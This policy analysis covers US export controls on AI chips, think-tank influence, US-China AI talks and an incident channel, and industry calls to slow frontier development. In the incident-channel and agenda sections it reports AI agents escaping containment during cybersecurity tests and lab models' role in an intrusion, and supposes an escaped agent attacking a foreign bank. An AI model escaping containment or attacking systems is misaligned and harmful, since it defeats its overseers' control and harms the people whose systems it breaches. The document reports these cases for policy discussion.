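Critics argue that the controls cost American companies revenue they could have spent on research, and lead Chinese companies to invest in replacing the American products they cannot buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long made this case. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States was best served when the world's AI ran on American technology, though he also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips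 first and have more of them than anyone else.

Allen replied with the examples of solar cells and electric cars. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, yet China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers, who now also supply its Chinese rivals. Allen added that controls might not have prevented China's rise in either industry. The two cases show that China can become self-reliant without being provoked, which refutes the view that trade prevents self-reliance, but they don't show that provocation has no effect.

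Allen conceded that the controls had made China try harder. After the action against ZTE, Chinese leaders put much more emphasis on self-reliance. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its production, although no significant controls applied to it at the time. But Allen distinguished China's desire to replace foreign equipment from its ability to do so. He cited a 2024 forecast by the equity research firm Bernstein Research that China would probably beat its official 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. He thought progress depended more on how difficult each technology was than on how strictly Washington controlled it. Exports can also help China catch up. Before October 2022, equipment suppliers helped Chinese customers plan factories and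 fix problems, and industry sources told Allen that some even did research for them.

Toner is a little more cautious. She said China had assumed since at least 2015 that it could not rely on the United States, so the equipment controls probably changed little. She considered the effect of the chip controls more debatable.

In response to the objection that controls cost companies revenue, Allen quoted ASML's finance chief, who said that the company forecast sales from global demand for chips, regardless of where they were made. If a factory is not built in China, someone builds it elsewhere and buys the same machines. This argument works well for advanced equipment but less well for AI chips, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, and Nvidia loses that revenue.

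Allen answered critics of the controls with a thought experiment in which the United States sold nuclear submarines to China without restriction. By the critics' logic, the American lead should grow, because American shipbuilders would earn more and China would have less need to build its own submarines. Allen thought it obvious that China would buy the submarines, copy them and keep paying its own shipyards.

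The example shows that revenue and dependence cannot justify selling just anything. It fits chipmaking machines fairly well, since a buyer can take them apart and learn from them. It fits chips less well, for three reasons:

- A company that takes an H200 apart still lacks the machines to make one, which is Allen's own point about SMIC.
- A submarine builder has one customer, the state, which will support it whatever happens. Chinese chipmakers also sell to private companies, many of which would rather buy from Nvidia.
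- Much of the example's force comes from the danger of a Chinese navy with American submarines. Whether AI chips are that dangerous is part of what the two sides dispute.

Events in 2026 also partly contradicted the story. Allen expected China to buy eagerly if given the chance, but when Washington offered the H200, Beijing held back most of the shipments. That counts against his prediction but supports his larger claim that no American policy will persuade China to give up on self-reliance. Toner had suggested in 2025 that Beijing's refusal of an earlier Nvidia chip might be a bargaining position. A year later, with hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong warehouses, that explanation looks less likely.

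Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, helps roughly quantify the disagreement. It estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use. It compares strict enforcement with a more commercial policy, under which Chinese companies would rent computing power from large US cloud providers.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
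|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce the larger gap in both columns. The critics would call this comparison unfair, because strict controls are what make Chinese production grow quickly. If they are entirely right, the choice is between the top left and the bottom right of the table. The gap in 2030 is then fivefold either way, but strict controls would still produce a much larger gap in 2027, twelvefold against sevenfold. On these estimates, the self-reliance objection is decisive only for people who care more about the 2030s than about the next few years, and people who expect AI to begin improving itself soon have the opposite priority.

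In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for CSIS, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and that Washington should combine narrower restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Allen could agree with much of this, since he told the senators to try to make Chinese self-reliance as expensive and complicated as possible, which is also a policy of delay.

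Toner thinks companies exaggerate what China can already supply. When American firms wanted to sell hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, they argued that China would make the same deal if Washington refused. She called this "totally disconnected from the reality of what they can do". James says Chinese-made chips had taken over China's own market by August 2026. That is progress, but it doesn't show that China has chips to spare for the Gulf, because its home market is protected and its companies are still short of computing power.

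### Chips that report on their users

Matheny's proposal is one of several ideas for building oversight into the hardware. CNAS, where Scharre works, published research in 2024 on "secure, governable chips", which would have mechanisms to help regulators check or limit how people use them. For instance, a chip might confirm its location or stop working unless the exporter renewed a licence, so regulators could stop treating every sale as irreversible.

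Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Location tracking does more to keep a lead over China than to prevent a catastrophe, because it does not reveal what someone is training on a chip. Chips that could reveal dangerous training would be harder to build, and owners with physical access to them would have years to look for a way around the safeguards.

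The purposes of the controls conflict. Someone who wants the largest possible lead over China should refuse to sell it any advanced chips, but someone who mainly wants early warning of dangerous projects might prefer China to use American chips with built-in monitoring, because Washington won't be able to monitor Huawei's. Renting China access to chips would be better still for early warning, since a data centre's operator can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut the customer off. The November rule blocks much of this renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued it, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on physical chips, and did not mention watching for dangerous AI.

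### The charge against the think tanks

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that a small network gave the Biden administration its chip strategy. It names Schmidt and his organisation SCSP, along with CSET and RAND, which both received money from Open Philanthropy. On this account, people in the network believed AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner a permanent advantage, so Washington set out to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.

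The article includes no reply from Schmidt, SCSP, CSET or RAND. Toner's remarks from the previous September come closest to an answer from CSET. She did not deny that CSET's research contributed to the controls, but she said its early work focused on chipmaking equipment and based its case on how few companies could supply that equipment. That argument does not depend on AGI being close. She also described CSET as independent and said advocacy was not its main purpose.

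The best evidence for the charge is *WIRED* reporting, cited by Transformer, that traced key work on the controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Schmidt's commission had recommended tighter equipment controls the year before the October 2022 rules. CSET did its first research on the subject in 2019, when Matheny was its director. CSET's ideas therefore very likely reached the people who wrote the policy.

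The evidence does not show that the network invented chip controls, which the first Trump administration was already using against ZTE in April 2018, before CSET existed. Nor does it show that funders dictated the conclusions. Allen worked at CSIS, which takes money from Nvidia and ASML, yet he defended restrictions on both companies' products. He also embraced the comparison with the space race, while Toner, whose organisation was started with money from Open Philanthropy, rejects race framing.

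The network's influence has also had limits. Trump allowed H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang. When the Trump administration reversed course in November 2026, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule. The rule came out days after Huang temporarily lost his job over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

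## Would they negotiate with China over AI risk, or slow development down?

Most of the Washington specialists who have proposed official dialogue want to discuss a short list of dangers with Beijing, without offering it more advanced chips in return. They disagree about which dangers belong on the list and how far to trust China's promises. Whether to slow development is a separate question, which the leaders of AI companies forced into public debate in September 2026.

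### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, it failed because the two sides wanted to discuss different things. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

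In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), say this took a year of "grinding diplomacy". The agreement covers only the final decision, so either country can still let AI interpret radar data or rank the options for a president who has minutes to decide. Stokes and Remler therefore want experts from both sides to work out what human control means in practice.

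China raised AI again when Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but no talks followed. The two leaders discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. They agreed on a new Board of Trade, but it appeared to cover only "non-sensitive goods" and exclude AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

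In September, China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese and US officials had held a first AI dialogue during their latest trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs at the White House on 24 September. Even so, over the next two days both governments announced that they had established a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's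 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

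Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

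Those are two different rules. A ship's defences that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor would break the first but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

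As of early December 2026, the dialogue has met at least once. The governments have agreed to create the incident channel but have not shown that it is operating. Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne mentions a separate meeting of experts in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange went beyond the leaders' conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

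### What an incident channel could do

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would see an attack from American servers and have to decide whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt warning that nobody had ordered the attack could prevent retaliation. Stokes and Remler raised this kind of case in May, when they asked what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target or one country's autonomous ship hits another's.

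The first half of that scenario soon happened. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, a later CNAS publication.

The July attack on Hugging Face also exposed a weakness in the plan, because OpenAI did not disclose its models' role until days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A fast channel between capitals would help only if companies reported incidents to their governments just as quickly. The government receiving a warning would also want to see logs or other evidence before standing down, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

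### What belongs on the agenda

Stokes and Remler would start with military AI, which they call the "most tractable" subject because both countries want to avoid an unintended war. Other subjects are harder, they argue, because China's use of AI against dissidents and mutual distrust over COVID-19 complicate any discussion of misuse, and American and Chinese companies are competing for the same customers. They want to move the nuclear discussion down to working-level experts and extend talks to conventional weapons.

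Singer would start with misuse, for nearly the opposite reason. A model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can help someone cause a catastrophe anywhere, so neither government can contain the danger alone. Singer proposes that the two sides compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise "red teams", the people who try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not have them share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous.

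Singer thinks such a conversation is more realistic than it was in Geneva because China now invests more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. This is good evidence that some Chinese researchers take the subject seriously, but weaker evidence that China's government, which chooses the delegation, does too.

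Bill Drexel is much more sceptical. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel calls the American focus on catastrophic risk "counterproductive". Many developing countries suspect that strict safety rules would keep them from using AI fully, and China has encouraged that suspicion. Drexel also thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of danger. If so, persuading the world to use American AI may reduce the risk more than a limited agreement with Beijing would.

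Yet Drexel rates the potential for US-Chinese cooperation on catastrophic risk as "medium-low", higher than for the report's other three subjects, which are the norms of war, state power and bioethics. Drexel also recommends continued diplomacy on military AI, nuclear command and, less publicly, AI safety. Drexel and Singer therefore disagree partly about how publicly Washington should talk. The argument about safety culture has held up less well, because American companies were responsible for the escapes of 2026. Those escapes do not show that Chinese laboratories are safer, but they weaken the assumption that spreading American AI spreads safe AI.

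Among the seven, Scharre is closest to Stokes and Remler. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 CNAS paper, he and Megan Lamberth argued that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible but that countries might agree to restrict particular ones. They thought success would depend on how much military value a weapon had, how horrible people found it and whether countries could enforce a limit. This fits his fear of a "flash war", because armed forces that will not give up AI altogether might still accept rules for the few situations in which a machine's mistake could start or widen a war.

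Allen knows the practical difficulty from his time at the Pentagon. In 2022 he published a CSIS article titled *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI: China's Military Does Not Want to Talk*. The 2026 agreements have not fully resolved that problem. China's foreign ministry announced the planned memorandum on crisis communications, and the US Treasury secretary announced the understanding on military decisions, but neither announcement shows that officers of the People's Liberation Army have begun to discuss AI with their American counterparts.

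At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Schmidt called on the United States and China to work together to keep AI under human control. The sabotage plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* also requires the two governments to talk, if only to make their threats predictable.

Toner doubts that China's leaders are as committed to AGI as the top American companies are. If she is right, Beijing would give up less than Washington by promising not to race to superintelligence, and Chinese negotiators might accept such a promise readily. The Americans would also learn less from it about China's intentions. This follows from her view, but she has not proposed it.

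In 2023 Matheny called for studying how Xi gets information. Such research would help anyone preparing for negotiations, but his call for it does not show what Matheny himself would negotiate about. It is also unclear where Murdick and Meserole stand on official dialogue, and whether any of the three has taken part in unofficial talks.

| Subject | Who would discuss it | What the governments had announced by December 2026 |
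|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Stokes and Remler; Drexel | Humans will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Military accidents | Stokes and Remler | A planned memorandum on crisis communications |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Singer | Plans to compare methods of testing models |
| Loss of control | Schmidt; Drexel, less publicly | An incident channel without published procedures |

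### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease its export controls and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer says the United States should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, and thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also separates talks about particular dangers from any relaxation of the wider competition, an approach he calls "Targeted Dialogue, Maximum Pressure".

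The exchange would be lopsided because China could abandon a safety commitment at any time, but the United States could not recall chips it had already delivered. Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed would reduce this problem, but few chips in use today could be licensed this way.

Washington has also weakened its bargaining position. It allowed H200 sales with no reported safety commitment in return, and Bessent has since described a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own supply. China might still make concessions for better chips or for chipmaking machines. The machines would probably interest Beijing most, but Allen considers the controls on them the most important of all, so supporters of export controls would be least willing to relax these.

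The new dialogue could still revive the idea of exchanging AI safety tests for access to chips. Officials held September's AI talks within the trade consultations, where it is normal to bargain over tariffs and purchases, for example by offering to buy soybeans in return for lower duties. Negotiators may be tempted to bargain over safety tests in the same way.

### Would Beijing keep its word?

Critics say diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing and that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. They reply that American officials can use talks to give a rival firm warnings and explain how the United States would respond to particular actions. They add that Washington already has principles for military AI, which 54 other countries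 support, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without accepting new limits on American forces.

The second reply explains why a deal need not restrict the United States much, but it leaves out the other half of the objection, which is how Washington would know whether China was complying. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same from above as one that does not, and its owner can switch it from one mode to the other with a software update.

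Some forms of cooperation, such as talks between experts about testing methods, don't need verification. If the Chinese experts are dishonest, the Americans waste a little time and perhaps learn nothing. That makes Singer's agenda fairly safe, though also modest. Limits on what each country may build or use do need verification, because a country that obeys them can fall behind one that cheats.

A promise can also hold without inspectors if both governments would want to keep it anyway. The nuclear commitment nearly meets that condition, since no leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war. The broader promise that Bessent described is more likely to be broken, because the pressure for speed that worries Scharre would be strongest in a war, when the promise would matter most.

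Drexel instead concludes from the limits of diplomacy that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible. He argues that rough equality with an uncooperative China would produce a race to the bottom in standards. But if a lead of a few months is already close to the equality he fears, Washington has to manage that danger now, while it tries to widen the lead.

### The call to slow down

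On the weekend of 12 September 2026, the leaders of several major AI companies called for slower development of frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his case in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Three days later, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* examined the proposals (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Anton Leicht explained that AI models were helping researchers build better models faster and faster, while safety measures kept failing and incidents inside the companies were increasing. Leicht said most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further.

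"Pacing" needs a definition before anyone can comply with it. A rule could apply when a model reaches a certain capability, or it could limit how much compute a company uses to develop new models rather than run existing ones. The first rule could fail if tests miss a dangerous ability, and the second could fail if a company relabels research as ordinary use.

Amodei suggested embedding independent evaluators in each company and giving them access to its unreleased models, logs and internal communications. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a separate statement calling for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Singer warned that verification science is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

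Even if the American companies agreed on a rule, they would need the government's help. Leicht noted that some people believe Trump could use antitrust law against companies that coordinate a slowdown, and if even one large developer refused to join, the risk could remain almost as high as before. Trump showed no interest, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributed China's response partly to its fierce opposition to anything that might contain its economy, and thought Beijing's position could change as Chinese companies found evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

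Even if Beijing changed its mind, embedded evaluators would be hard to extend to China. Beijing would have to let outsiders read the internal messages of its leading laboratories, or Washington would have to trust evaluators Beijing had chosen. American laboratories would pose the same problem with the roles reversed. But some slowing might happen without an agreement if Toner is right that Chinese companies are fast followers.

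The September summit, less than two weeks later, produced a dialogue and an incident channel but no agreement to slow development. In November Bessent was still arguing that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

It is unclear whether any of the seven has endorsed or rejected Amodei's proposal, but some of their statements from before it bear on its main points. Scharre's 2023 warnings about uncoordinated competition support its goal but do not show whether he would accept its method. Toner rejects the framing of AI as a race, which is compatible with a slower pace. But she fears concentrated power, and might object if slowing down left frontier development to a handful of approved companies.

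Schmidt and his co-authors rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain governments, while Amodei's plan relies on consent and inspection. Someone could support both, or think that either makes the other unnecessary. Meserole has the most direct connection to the proposal, since Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the organisation he runs, but their chief executives' call for a slowdown is not evidence of his view.
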